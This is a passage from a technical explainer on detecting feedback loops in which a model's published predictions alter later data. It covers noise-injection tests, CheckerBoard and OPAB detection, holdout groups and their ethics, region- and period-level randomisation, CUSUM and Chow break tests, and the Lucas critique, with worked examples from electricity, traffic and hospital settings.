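β = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

A slope of 0.1 means that publishing a score 1 unit higher raises the next day's score by 0.1. The engineers can measure this effect without knowing whether it came through clicks, advertisements or another team's software. They also don't have to switch the model off, which can be difficult when other systems depend on its output.

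The precision of the estimate depends on how much the next prediction varies for other reasons, which Wager and colleagues call natural noise:

standard error = natural noise / (added noise × √number of cases)

With natural noise of 0.5, added noise of 0.25 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.5/(0.25 × 316), or about 0.006, so a slope of 0.02 would be more than three standard errors from zero. The paper's simulations used the same noise levels and number of cases, but both days' predictions contained natural noise. That makes the next prediction harder to anticipate from the current one and can raise the standard error to about 0.009. Halving the added noise doubles the standard error, so the engineers would need four times as many cases to compensate.

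The engineers should remove differences they can already predict from the natural noise. If scores vary between results with a standard deviation of 2, a simple regression has a standard error of 0.025. But a result with a high score today will probably have a high score tomorrow, so the engineers can predict tomorrow's score from today's and run the regression on only the remainder. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.006. Without this step, they would need 16 times as many cases for the same precision.

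Real feedback often isn't linear. If the electricity company texts customers only when the forecast exceeds 80, noise of up to 2 units can change whether they get a text only for original forecasts between 78 and 82. Wager and colleagues therefore also fit a flexible curve that can include a jump at a point the engineers choose in advance. This requires enough cases near the jump, however many there are in total.

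Even with a flexible curve, the method can't detect an effect that is the same for every prediction. Suppose any message from the company leads customers to cut demand by 5 units, whatever forecast it contains. Adding 2 units to the forecast then has the same effect as subtracting 2, so the slope is zero even though releasing the forecast lowered the peak. To detect this effect, the company has to compare sending a message with sending none.

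Regressing the next prediction on the noise detects feedback only when a prediction changes the model's later inputs. If it changes an outcome that never becomes an input, the engineers have to regress that outcome on the noise instead. They also have to wait long enough, because a response that takes a month won't appear in the next day's data.

In what they call a pilot study, Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to log files from a classifier in a search engine. About half a dozen rules raised a feature's next value by a random amount if the feature was already high and the published prediction was positive. They simulated five periods with added noise of 0.1. The estimate had roughly the right shape, even though the artificial feedback depended on more than the prediction and so broke an assumption of the method. This is encouraging evidence that the method can find such feedback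 in realistic data, but it doesn't show that the search engine itself had a loop.

Noise makes predictions slightly worse while engineers add it. In the linear case, the expected squared error from ignoring feedback is β² times the average squared prediction. If that average is 4, a slope β of 0.125 adds an error of 0.0625, the same as adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every prediction. Permanent noise at that level would therefore do more harm than a weaker loop. Wager and colleagues suggest using the method as an early warning when changes elsewhere in a system could create new feedback. Engineers could limit the loss of accuracy by adding noise to only a small share of predictions.

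The same approach could work for a chat assistant, where developers can't add a number to a reply. They could randomly choose between two acceptable replies, one more agreeable than the other, and compare what users write next. Because a user's next prompt depends mainly on their own conversation, each conversation would provide a nearly independent test. But randomising a single reply would not reveal the effect of fifty agreeable ones. To measure that, developers would have to assign users to different versions of the assistant for weeks.

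### Alternating predictions to see which cases return

A fraudster may try similar payments again if one goes through, or give up if the bank blocks it. The loop works by changing which payments arrive later, so adding noise to the scores of existing payments and scoring those payments again wouldn't reveal it.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this kind of feedback, called CheckerBoard detection. The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, a bank might treat all payments below 100 euros as genuine and the rest as fraudulent, then swap the two labels every 1,000 payments. If treating payments as genuine attracts similar ones, the mix should shift towards small payments before the first swap and towards larger ones after it.

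The detector measures how the proportions of correctly and incorrectly labelled cases change between the first 100 and last 100 cases of each period, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ. Ordinary drift is unlikely to reverse every time the labels do. But a fixed schedule might coincide with another cycle, such as weekday and weekend spending, so reversing the labels at random times would be safer.

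Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. In most of their experiments, a matching prediction made similar cases more common. The table shows two additional experiments, one where matching predictions made similar cases rarer and one where they made similar cases more common for only one of the two classes. The strength is how much each matching prediction changed the weight that determines how often similar cases appear.

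| Feedback strength | Alarms when similar cases become rarer | Alarms when one class becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector nearly always found strong feedback, but at the lowest feedback strength it raised no more alarms than it did with no feedback. Across all the experiments, the false detection rate ranged from 0 to 20 percent. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe this as low, but they had set the test's significance level at 0.01, which should produce a false alarm in about 1 percent of tests. Testing both classes could raise the rate to about 2 percent. Even at that rate, five or more false alarms in 50 runs would be very unlikely, so the test's assumptions probably didn't hold in some settings.

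Suppose 10 of 100 systems have a feedback loop and the detector finds all 10. If it also raises an alarm for 20 percent of the other 90 systems, it produces 18 false alarms, and only about a third of its alarms are correct. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, more than four fifths of its alarms would be correct. A bank could estimate its own false alarm rate by running the detector on labels that it records but never acts on, since any alarm would then be false.

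The detector worked under both sudden and gradual ordinary drift in the simulated data, except when sudden changes came more often than the label reversals. Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that it could still fail if a group of cases gradually moved from one region of the pattern to the other within a single period. Longer periods allow more time for feedback to develop, but also for such a move.

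The detector was harder to use alongside a working model. When the model made random predictions, and so caused no consistent feedback, it could handle up to 75 percent of cases before detection became much worse. When the model caused feedback of its own, detection was already worse at 25 percent. Gower-Winter and colleagues attribute this to the model quickly bringing the data to a stable state, after which there was little change left to detect. The detector can therefore miss a loop that has already settled.

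They also added feedback to three existing datasets. The detector found all but the weakest feedback in the data on drinking water and loans. It failed at every feedback strength on the credit card data, which is much like the bank's case because only 0.172 percent of the payments were fraudulent. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, so the bank in the example would have to block genuine payments and let fraudulent ones through. That may be acceptable for a small random sample but hardly for every payment.

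### Comparing outcomes after random predictions

Gower-Winter and Krempl call their coin-toss test for outcome feedback OPAB, short for Outcome Performativity A/B Detection. It uses a chi-squared test to compare the outcomes after predictions of 0 with those after predictions of 1. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts in the two groups are from the counts expected if both groups had the same outcome rate. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a statistic above 3.841 counts as a difference.

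If a proportion α₀ of cases has the outcome after a prediction of 0, and a proportion α₁ after a prediction of 1, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the required number of cases per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For example, suppose 10 percent of borrowers default after one prediction and 15 percent after the other. The rates sum to 0.25, so the numerator in brackets is 0.5 − 0.0625, or 0.4375. They differ by 0.05, so the denominator is 0.005. Dividing gives 87.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 336 borrowers per group.

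A sample of 336 borrowers per group is too small for a reliable test. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula by setting the statistic, calculated from the average counts, equal to 3.841. But actual counts vary around the average. At this sample size, the observed difference will be smaller than average about half the time, and the test will then usually miss the effect. The study therefore has only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

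Researchers often aim for an 80 percent chance of detection, which they call the *power* of the test. In this example, that requires about 690 borrowers per group, and 90 percent power requires about 920. Doubling the result of the formula gives roughly the number needed for 80 percent power.

| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
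| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 690 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 1,227 | 2,500 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,219 | 14,750 |

Halving the difference between outcome rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *region of indistinguishability* for combinations of outcome rates too close to tell apart with the available number of cases. A study that finds no effect therefore rules out only effects large enough for it to detect.

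Random predictions can also differ from those a real model would make. A doctor will ignore a prediction that a patient with a sprained ankle will die, but might change a seriously ill patient's treatment in response to a believable prediction. Including many implausible predictions could therefore make the average effect look smaller than it would be after release. Waiting for outcomes is another difficulty, particularly for loans, where a borrower may default years after the prediction.

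For a test on real data, Gower-Winter and Krempl needed records of randomly assigned predictions. They found no dataset collected to study such feedback, so they used the Open Bandits data from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN. The website had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the left and right positions as two predictions and clicks as the outcome.

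They found a difference in clicks on men's items (p = 0.014) but not on women's (p = 0.87). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if position had no effect. Even allowing for two tests, 0.014 is fairly good evidence that position mattered for men's items. But the effect was tiny. The method detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 recommendations, and in only 9 percent of samples of 10,000.

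Clicks were rare, which made each recommendation less informative. When Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded most of the recommendations without clicks, so that clicks made up half of the data, the detection rate for samples of 1,000 rose from 5 to 23 percent. But this wouldn't make a new experiment much smaller, because a website where fewer than 1 percent of recommendations lead to a click would still have to show more than 50,000 to collect the 500 clicks such a sample needs.

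The case study shows that the test can detect a small effect of randomly assigned positions in a large dataset. The experiment changed the positions of items without changing any model's predictions. The result is still relevant because recommendation systems often use their predictions to decide where items appear, so an effect of position could become part of a feedback loop.

### Withholding the prediction

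Sometimes receiving any message changes people's behaviour, regardless of the number in it. Adding noise to the number misses this effect, but comparing people who receive the model's output with a holdout group who don't can reveal it. The model should still make predictions for the holdout, without showing them to anyone, so that analysts can compare similar cases across the two groups. The Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram warnings did this with its control group.

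In the hospital example, flagged patients had a 40 percent risk of cardiac arrest without treatment and a 20 percent risk with it. If the hospital withholds warnings for half of its patients, it needs about 80 flagged patients in each group to detect this difference with 80 percent power. One patient in five is flagged, so the test takes about 800 patients. Withholding the warnings leads to about 16 more arrests.

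If the hospital withholds warnings for only a tenth of its patients, it needs about 45 flagged patients in the holdout and 400 outside it. Only 9 additional arrests then occur in the holdout, but the test needs more than 2,000 patients, so it takes much longer. If the warnings are harmful, a small holdout also exposes more patients to them before the hospital finds out.

Holdouts that provide data for retraining need a different calculation. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, express the total cost as

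total cost = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number in the holdout. k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score fitted to n held-out patients. A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate, but fewer patients benefit from it.

Suppose 12 percent of patients have an arrest without a score, and a perfect score would reduce this to 8 percent. A score fitted to n patients adds 8/n to the 8 percent, so one fitted to 200 patients is no better than none. For 10,000 patients, the formula gives these results:

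| Patients in the holdout | Expected arrests |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,200 |
| 1,414 | 905 |
| 5,000 | 1,008 |

The best holdout size is 1,414, or 14 percent of the patients. With a million patients, it would be about 14,000, or 1.4 percent. A larger population therefore needs a larger holdout, but each patient is less likely to be in it. This calculation depends on the assumed learning curve, and a hospital would have to estimate its own.

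Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely but has slight risks, so doctors don't prescribe it to everyone. In the proposed holdout, doctors would decide about aspirin without the score, as they did before its release. Patients who received a score but no aspirin can't replace this group, because their doctors had already seen the score and decided against treatment.

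The comparison will also make the effect look smaller than it is if doctors learn which factors affect the score and apply the same reasoning to patients in the holdout. A hospital could avoid this by assigning some doctors only to patients with scores and others only to patients without them, but the analysis would then have to allow for differences between the doctors.

### Who goes without

Patients in a holdout may be worse off so that others can benefit. Ansari and colleagues compare continuously withholding a tool's output to running a randomised trial that never ends. They warn that once clinicians rely on the tool and it has become standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk or give them less than their fair share of resources.

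Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have a holdout, because a holdout leaves only a small group without predictions, while a biased score affects everybody. Under their assumptions, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N, if the hospital keeps an outdated score or refits it naively, but can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with a well-chosen holdout. If the number of patients rises a thousandfold, the holdout can keep the increase in excess cost to a hundredfold. This result doesn't establish how many patients a particular hospital needs before a holdout is worthwhile. It also depends on the assumption that no other method can remove the bias completely, so the case for a holdout is weaker where analysts have good records of why doctors treated each patient.

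In a random holdout, chance decides which patients lose the benefit of the score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, consider two alternatives. Patients could volunteer to go without the score, but volunteers might differ from other patients, which would make the next score less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Whole hospitals or areas could go without it, which would let each doctor treat all patients alike but could make care depend on where a patient lives. Chislett and colleagues argue that even consent doesn't justify a holdout if going without the score could cause serious harm. Two of them, Aslett and Liley, also worked on the mathematical case for holdouts, so the two papers are not independent support for the method.

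A holdout is easiest to justify when a hospital first introduces a score, because nobody yet knows whether the score helps. Most hospitals can't train staff on every ward at once. If they choose the order of the wards at random, those still waiting can serve as the holdout without losing anything they already had. Comparing the two groups shows whether the release created a loop, but the holdout ends once every ward has the score, so it can't keep supplying unaffected records for later versions.

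### When the holdout feels the loop

A holdout works only if people who don't see a prediction are also unaffected by it. Interference often prevents this on a shared road or power grid, where the predictions shown to other drivers or households also affect people in the holdout.

Suppose 1,000 drivers use a main road every morning, and the journey takes 30 minutes. A navigation company gives a randomly chosen half of them an app that recommends a side street when it is faster. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and the side street takes 16 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Drivers with the app switch until neither road is faster, after 350 cars have moved.

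The 650 cars still on the main road now take 23 minutes, and so do the 350 on the side street. Drivers with the app therefore take as long as drivers without it. An analyst who compares the two groups would conclude that the app has no effect on journey times, even though it has saved everyone 7 minutes. The app's original forecast of 30 minutes is now wrong for both groups.

In other cases, interference makes the effect look too large. Suppose nurses spend more time with patients they have been warned about and less with everyone else. The warnings lower flagged patients' risk from 40 to 20 percent, but raise the risk of similar patients in the holdout from 40 to 45 percent. The comparison shows a difference of 25 percentage points, although the warnings lowered flagged patients' risk by only 20.

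*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a company testing a new routing model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Like the pilot with ten drivers, such a test can miss what happens when many people change routes at once.

Adding noise separately for each driver doesn't reveal a loop that works through traffic. If the company raises the predicted journey time for half of the drivers and lowers it for the other half, their responses largely cancel, and the traffic hardly changes. The company has to give everyone on the road the same noise instead. This makes the test much less precise, because all the drivers on one morning now count as one case. With natural noise of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25, 100 mornings give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.006 for 100,000 independent cases.

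### Randomising regions or periods

The company can instead randomise whole towns, giving drivers the app in some towns but not in others, and compare average journey times. In the example, journeys would average 23 minutes in towns with the app and 30 minutes in similar towns without it. If the company gives the app to only half of the drivers in each selected town, it can also compare the other half with drivers in towns without the app. The drivers without the app in the selected towns would still save 7 minutes, and that gain must come from other drivers' responses.

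This comparison is wrong again if drivers who leave a jam in one town fill the roads of the next. The company could choose towns that are far apart or leave out the areas near their borders. Neither helps an electricity company much if a single wholesale price applies to the whole country, because households in districts without messages still pay a price that other households' responses have changed.

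Randomising regions also requires more people, because neighbours resemble each other. They have the same weather, similar houses and often similar working hours. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of people by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of people per region and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between regions. Suppose 15 percent of households run a washing machine during the evening peak, and a message would lower this to 10 percent. Randomising individual households requires about 690 households per group. If regions have 1,000 households each and ρ is 0.02, the factor is 21, so the company needs about 14,500 households, or 15 regions, per group.

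Adding more households to each region hardly helps. With a ρ of 0.02, a region never provides more information than 50 independent households would, even if it has a million. The company would still need at least 14 regions per group. With only four regions, two of which receive messages, there are six ways to choose the two. If the messages had no effect, the regions receiving them would still have the two lowest peaks one time in six.

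When everyone shares one system, the company can randomise periods instead. For example, it could toss a coin each afternoon to decide whether to publish that evening's forecast. All customers then respond together, as they would after a full release. But each evening counts as a single observation, even if the company has a million customers. If unrelated causes typically move the peak by 5 units, detecting an average effect of 2 units with 80 percent power takes about 98 evenings with a forecast and 98 without. With 60 cold evenings a year, the test would last more than three winters.

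One evening's message can also affect the next evening's demand. Suppose customers respond to a message by cutting demand by 5 units, but postpone 3 of those units to the next evening. If a coin toss decides each evening independently, postponed demand falls equally often on evenings with and without a message, and the comparison shows a reduction of 5. Yet if the company published its forecast every evening, the postponed washing would keep adding 3 units, and the peak would fall by only 2. Strict alternation would overstate the reduction even more, at 8 units, because all the postponed washing would fall on evenings without a forecast.

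Randomising whole weeks and discarding the first day or two of each would reduce this error. But a winter has only about 20 weeks, so the company would have far fewer observations. Neither nightly nor weekly randomisation would reveal responses that take months to develop, such as buying a machine with a timer or learning to ignore the texts.

### Choosing a method

The most precise methods compare individual cases, but they can miss a loop that works through conditions everyone shares. Randomising regions or periods can detect that loop, though this requires a much longer or larger experiment.

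| Method | What it detects | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to each prediction | Whether a higher prediction changes the next prediction or outcome | Many cases and slightly worse predictions | Effects that don't depend on the predicted value; shared effects if each person gets separate noise |
| CheckerBoard detection | Whether predictions attract or deter similar cases | Long periods of deliberately wrong predictions | Weak or settled loops; loops involving rare classes |
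| OPAB | Whether different predictions lead to different outcomes | Random predictions and outcomes that soon become known | Small effects; effects that cancel out between groups |
| Individual holdout | The effect of receiving the output compared with not receiving it | Withholding output that may be useful | Effects that also reach the holdout |
| Randomised regions | The combined effect of many people's responses | Many separate regions | Small effects; effects that cross borders |
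| Randomised periods | The combined effect in a system that everyone shares | Many periods and a quick response | Slow changes in habits; effects that carry over between periods |

The electricity company could start by varying messages between households, which would quickly show whether people respond. If they do, it could randomise messages by evening, sending every household the same forecast, to measure how far the peak moves. A company that has already released its model to everyone may be unable to withhold or change predictions, which would leave it with only its ordinary records.

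## Detecting the new loop from ordinary records

Ordinary records can reveal a loop only if they include the model's predictions as well as the outcomes. The electricity company keeps its meter readings because it has to send bills, but it may not have kept the forecasts it published last winter. Its engineers would then know how high demand was each evening, but not on which evenings the forecast had given customers a reason to cut it.

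*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) proposes a minimum record for each prediction: the time, the data available to the model, the model's version, the prediction, the rule that turned it into an action, the action, any human override, and the outcome. In the paper's example, a shop's model predicts that a product will run out. The shop restocks early and sales stay flat, just as they would for a product with steady demand. Someone with only the sales figures can't tell the two cases apart.

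To look for a loop, analysts also need to know whether and when anyone saw the prediction. A text that customers opened after the peak can't have lowered it. Analysts need the date of every change in which people or software receive the output. In the hypothetical case at Google, the classifier's builders didn't know that the advertising team had started using its scores. A log of every system that requested a score would have given them the date this began.

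Such a record can be hard to assemble because forecasting, decisions and logging often happen in separate software or departments. Xie and colleagues also point out that even a complete record isn't enough to identify the effect of an action. Analysts still have to compare evenings or patients where the output reached someone with those where it didn't.

### Testing for a break

The simplest comparison is between the time before release and the time after it. A *structural break* is a change in the relation that a model describes, such as the relation between temperature and demand. The economist Gregory Chow published a test in 1960 for a break at a known date. Analysts fit the relation once to all the records, then separately to the records before and after the date. If nothing has changed, the two separate fits should be only slightly better than the single one. The test statistic is

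F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate fits, n is the number of records, and k is the number of coefficients in each fit.

Suppose the company compares five cold evenings before release with five after it. The forecast minus the actual peak was 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1 on the first five evenings, and 6, 3, 5, 7 and 4 on the other five. The engineers are testing for a change in the average error, so they fit only an average, and k is 1. The averages are 0 before release and 5 after it, and the squared deviations from them add up to 10 in each period, or 20 in total. Around the overall average of 2.5, they add up to 82.5. F is the difference, 62.5, divided by 20/8, or 2.5, which gives 25. With ten records, a value above 5.3 counts as a break at the usual 5 percent significance level.

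Sometimes nobody knows the date, for instance because another team connected its software without telling anyone. The engineers could run Chow's test for every possible date and take the largest result, but testing more dates makes a large value more likely by chance, so the threshold has to be much higher. For continuous monitoring, they can use a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each evening they add the latest error to a running total and subtract a small allowance for ordinary fluctuations. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. The table uses the same ten evenings, an allowance of 1 and an alarm limit of 8.

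| Evening | Forecast minus peak | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 11 |
| 9 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 |

The total passes the limit on the eighth evening, the third after release. It was last at zero on the fifth evening, which suggests that the change began on the sixth. A lower limit would give an earlier alarm but more false alarms. This version detects only forecasts that are too high, so the engineers would need a second total for forecasts that are too low.

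Both methods can raise false alarms when errors on neighbouring evenings resemble each other. If the model underestimates how much an unusually damp cold spell raises demand, it will be wrong in the same direction all week, so five evenings provide little more information than one. A loop can also develop too slowly to cause a clear break at release. Fybish and Susnjak cite Khritankov's argument that a loop's effects may become visible only after people have used a model for some time.

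### Breaks without a loop

A break shows that something changed, but not what. The same is true of *drift detectors*, which usually compare old and new data with a test statistic, as *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) explains. Gower-Winter and colleagues developed their CheckerBoard test because ordinary detectors can't show whether a model caused the drift. An alarm from a detector that monitors only a model's inputs may not even mean that the predictions have become worse. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), input drift is only weakly correlated with loss of performance.

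An alarm can go off when no loop is possible. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used a CUSUM to monitor a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on hospital records from January 2018 to May 2019, then applied it to stored records of later patients. The CUSUM started to rise in May 2020 and set off the alarm late that year. Feng and colleagues list three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. They also set the false alarm rate at 20 percent, so chance can't be ruled out. But the model can't have caused the change, because it had never guided anyone's care.

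Some ordinary causes produce the same errors as successful warnings. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved rapidly (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*). Better surgery brought deaths below the predicted number, as an effective response to the score would have. Jenkins and colleagues also cite nine real examples in which a change in how staff measured a model's inputs made its predictions less accurate.

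Changes in record-keeping can be just as misleading. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. Because of mislabelling, the recorded frequency of the conditions they wanted to predict varied between years, and they had to choose their training years accordingly. If a hospital starts recording fewer cases of sepsis in the month it releases a sepsis score, the score may appear to be preventing them.

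That study also shows that monitoring only the AUC can miss a break. The models' AUC didn't differ significantly between years for any condition, but their calibration had shifted for sepsis and delirium, though not for acute kidney injury.

Knowing the release date isn't enough to isolate the model's effect if other things, such as staff training and the layout of patient records, changed on the same date. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that a clinical system changes whenever somebody updates its model, instructions or tools, or the record templates it reads. The log should therefore include the dates of these changes and of any changes in who receives the output.

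### Comparing sites

Comparing places with and without the release can help separate its effect from other changes. Suppose the company sends messages only in the north but still computes forecasts for the south. Before the release, forecasts exceed the peak by an average of 1 unit in the north and 2 in the south. Afterwards, they exceed it by 9 in the north and 5 in the south. The error grew by 8 units in the north and 3 in the south. If a nationwide change, such as cheaper heat pumps, explains 3 units of growth in both regions, the messages account for the other 5 in the north. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*.

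The calculation assumes that without the messages, the error would have grown by the same amount in both regions. The engineers can check whether the error changed in parallel in both regions in earlier winters. If it did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven, since a local factory closure could still break the pattern in the release year. The result would also be misleading if the company chose the north because demand there had just been unusually high. Demand would probably have fallen back anyway, and the calculation would count that fall as an effect of the messages. Interference between the regions, for example through a shared wholesale price, would distort the result too.

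A staggered release provides several comparisons. Suppose the company starts sending messages in one district in November, another in December and a third in January. If the errors grow in each district just after its start date, a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. But if the company timed each release to coincide with the installation of new meters in that district, the meters would explain the pattern equally well.

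The engineers should also compare each new district only with districts that don't yet receive messages. Suppose customers in the first district cut demand by 5 units in December and by 8 in January, as more of them buy timers for their washing machines. The third district starts receiving messages in January and cuts demand by 5. Because demand in the first district fell by another 3 units that month, the third district seems to have cut only 2 when the two are compared. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021) that a common statistical method makes such comparisons automatically.

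### Patterns that point to a loop

If everyone received the output on the same day, there are no comparison sites, but the errors may still show signs of the loop. In the demand example, forecasts up to 80 are correct, and each unit above 80 adds half a unit to the error, so the error depends on the published number. A model can also make its largest errors on its highest forecasts for other reasons. For instance, it may assume that demand keeps rising in a straight line as the temperature falls, although on the coldest evenings every heater is already on. If the control room's old forecasts, which no customer saw, had the same pattern of errors, the messages aren't needed to explain it.

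A cut-off gives stronger evidence. Suppose customers get a text only when the forecast exceeds 80, and any text leads them to cut demand by 5 units. Evenings with forecasts of 79 and 81 have almost the same weather, so the weather can hardly explain a sudden 5-unit difference in demand between them. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. It would fail if the control room also paid factories to shut down whenever the forecast exceeded 80, or if staff sometimes raised a forecast of 79 so that the text would go out. It also measures the response only near the cut-off, where there may be few evenings to compare.

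Errors caused by people's responses should grow as the output reaches more people. If forecasts are 1 unit too high when 10% of households receive them, 4 units at 40% and 8 units at 80%, a loop is a natural explanation. But subscriptions and home insulation both usually increase over time, so insulation could also explain the growing error. Comparing districts in the same month removes the common trend, although districts with many subscribers may also have newer houses. An outage of the text service can be more informative, because it briefly reduces the number of recipients to zero. If the forecasts become accurate during the outage and too high again afterwards, insulation can't be the reason. This comparison is useless if the cause of the outage also affected demand, as a storm that cut off both the text service and the power would.

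The third clue is a new oscillation whose period fits the timing of the message cycle. A company that refits its model every month and overcorrects each time causes swings that repeat every two months. In the traffic example, drivers with information 15 minutes old caused swings that repeated about every hour, four times the delay. But regular events can produce similar rhythms, such as factory shifts that start on the hour or power companies changing their output at the boundaries of trading periods.

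The best check is whether the length of the swings changes with the publication delay. When the Dutch grid operator, TenneT, temporarily published its figures after five minutes instead of two, swings caused by those figures should have become longer, while swings caused by the trading timetable should have stayed the same length. Measuring their length would therefore test the battery explanation better than counting the quarter-hours that contained swings.

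### Does a fitted relation survive a change of policy?

Analysts who have established that people respond may still not know whether the response will stay the same when the messages change again. Economists face this question with government policy. According to the Lucas critique, coefficients estimated under one policy may change under another. Robert Engle and David Hendry set out a way to test for this in *Testing superexogeneity and invariance in regression models* (1993).

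Their approach uses two equations. One describes how the policymaker sets a variable, such as an interest rate or a demand message, and the other describes how the outcome responds to that variable. The variable is *super-exogenous* if analysts can estimate the response from the second equation alone and that equation's coefficients stay the same when the policymaker's rule changes. To test the second condition, analysts find the dates on which the rule changed and add indicators for those dates to the outcome equation. If the indicators improve the fit by more than chance would, analysts conclude that the response changed when the rule did.

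Suppose the company has found from randomised messages that each unit of forecast above 80 cuts demand by 0.5. In the third winter, its managers secretly add 5 units to every forecast to get a larger response. On an evening when the forecast would have been 100, the old relation predicts that the cut will rise from 10 units to 12.5. But customers may notice that forecasts are now always too high and discount them. The cut then stays at 10, and demand is 2.5 units higher than predicted. The engineers can look for this by adding to their equation a variable that equals 1 in the third winter and 0 in the first two.

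With 60 cold evenings per winter and unrelated causes that typically move demand by 5 units, the standard error of the third-winter effect is about 0.8. The test would usually detect a discrepancy of 2.5. But if the managers had added only 1 unit and customers had discounted it, the discrepancy would be 0.5, and the test would detect it only about one time in ten, so finding no change would be almost no evidence that the relation is stable. Finding a change wouldn't prove that customers had discounted the margin, because something else might have raised demand that winter.

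The low power of these tests is central to a dispute about whether the Lucas critique matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the economic literature for *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995) and found virtually no empirical evidence that the critique applied. Many studies had tested for super-exogeneity and not rejected it. Jesper Lindé replied in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) with artificial data from a model economy in which people did change their behaviour when policy changed. The critique was therefore true by construction and its effects were large, but the tests had too little power to detect them reliably in samples of realistic size.

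Lindé's result makes the earlier failures to reject less informative, but it doesn't show that the relations in those studies had changed. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), by Glenn Rudebusch, offers an explanation compatible with both findings. In plausible models with forward-looking people, the shifts in American monetary policy over recent decades were too modest to change the fitted relations much. The critique can therefore be correct in principle and still make little difference when policy changes only slightly. This gives little reassurance to a company about to publish its first forecast, because going from no messages to a message every cold evening isn't a small change.

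### When treatment hides the outcome

In hospitals, effective treatment also prevents the events that would have confirmed a warning. Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that analysts can sometimes avoid this problem by looking only at patients who received no extra treatment, if they compare patients with the same predicted risk.

In the earlier example of a thousand patients, 200 were flagged with a 40 percent risk of cardiac arrest and 800 had a 5 percent risk. If doctors treat 150 of the flagged patients and halve their risk, 850 patients remain untreated. Of these, 20 flagged and 40 unflagged patients have an arrest, a rate of about 7 percent. The rate in the old records was 12 percent, so the hospital's patients seem to have become healthier. But among the 50 untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent, 20 have an arrest, exactly as predicted. A measure calculated separately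 for each level of predicted risk is called a *conditional* measure.

Comparing the overall arrest rate with the rate among untreated patients also helps detect the loop. Of all 200 flagged patients, treated and untreated, 50, or 25 percent, have an arrest. If the overall rate has fallen to 25 percent but is still 40 percent among untreated patients with the same score, treatment is a better explanation than a general improvement in health.

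This reasoning depends on one of two assumptions. The first is *conditional exchangeability*, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same score would have had the same risk without treatment. If doctors also use other recorded information, analysts can compare patients who match on that information too. The assumption fails if doctors treat the patients who look sickest, judging by signs that aren't in the records. The untreated flagged patients might then have a risk of only 25 percent, even though the score is right for the flagged group as a whole.

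The second assumption allows for this but requires the resulting error to stay constant. If the untreated patients' risk is always 15 points below that of the whole group, a rise in their risk from 25 to 35 percent still means that the group's risk rose by 10 points. Analysts can't test either assumption from ordinary records, because nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. The second is likely to fail when doctors come to trust a score more or less. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, the power to detect a change in risk fell by 30 percent when doctors' treatment habits changed at the same time.

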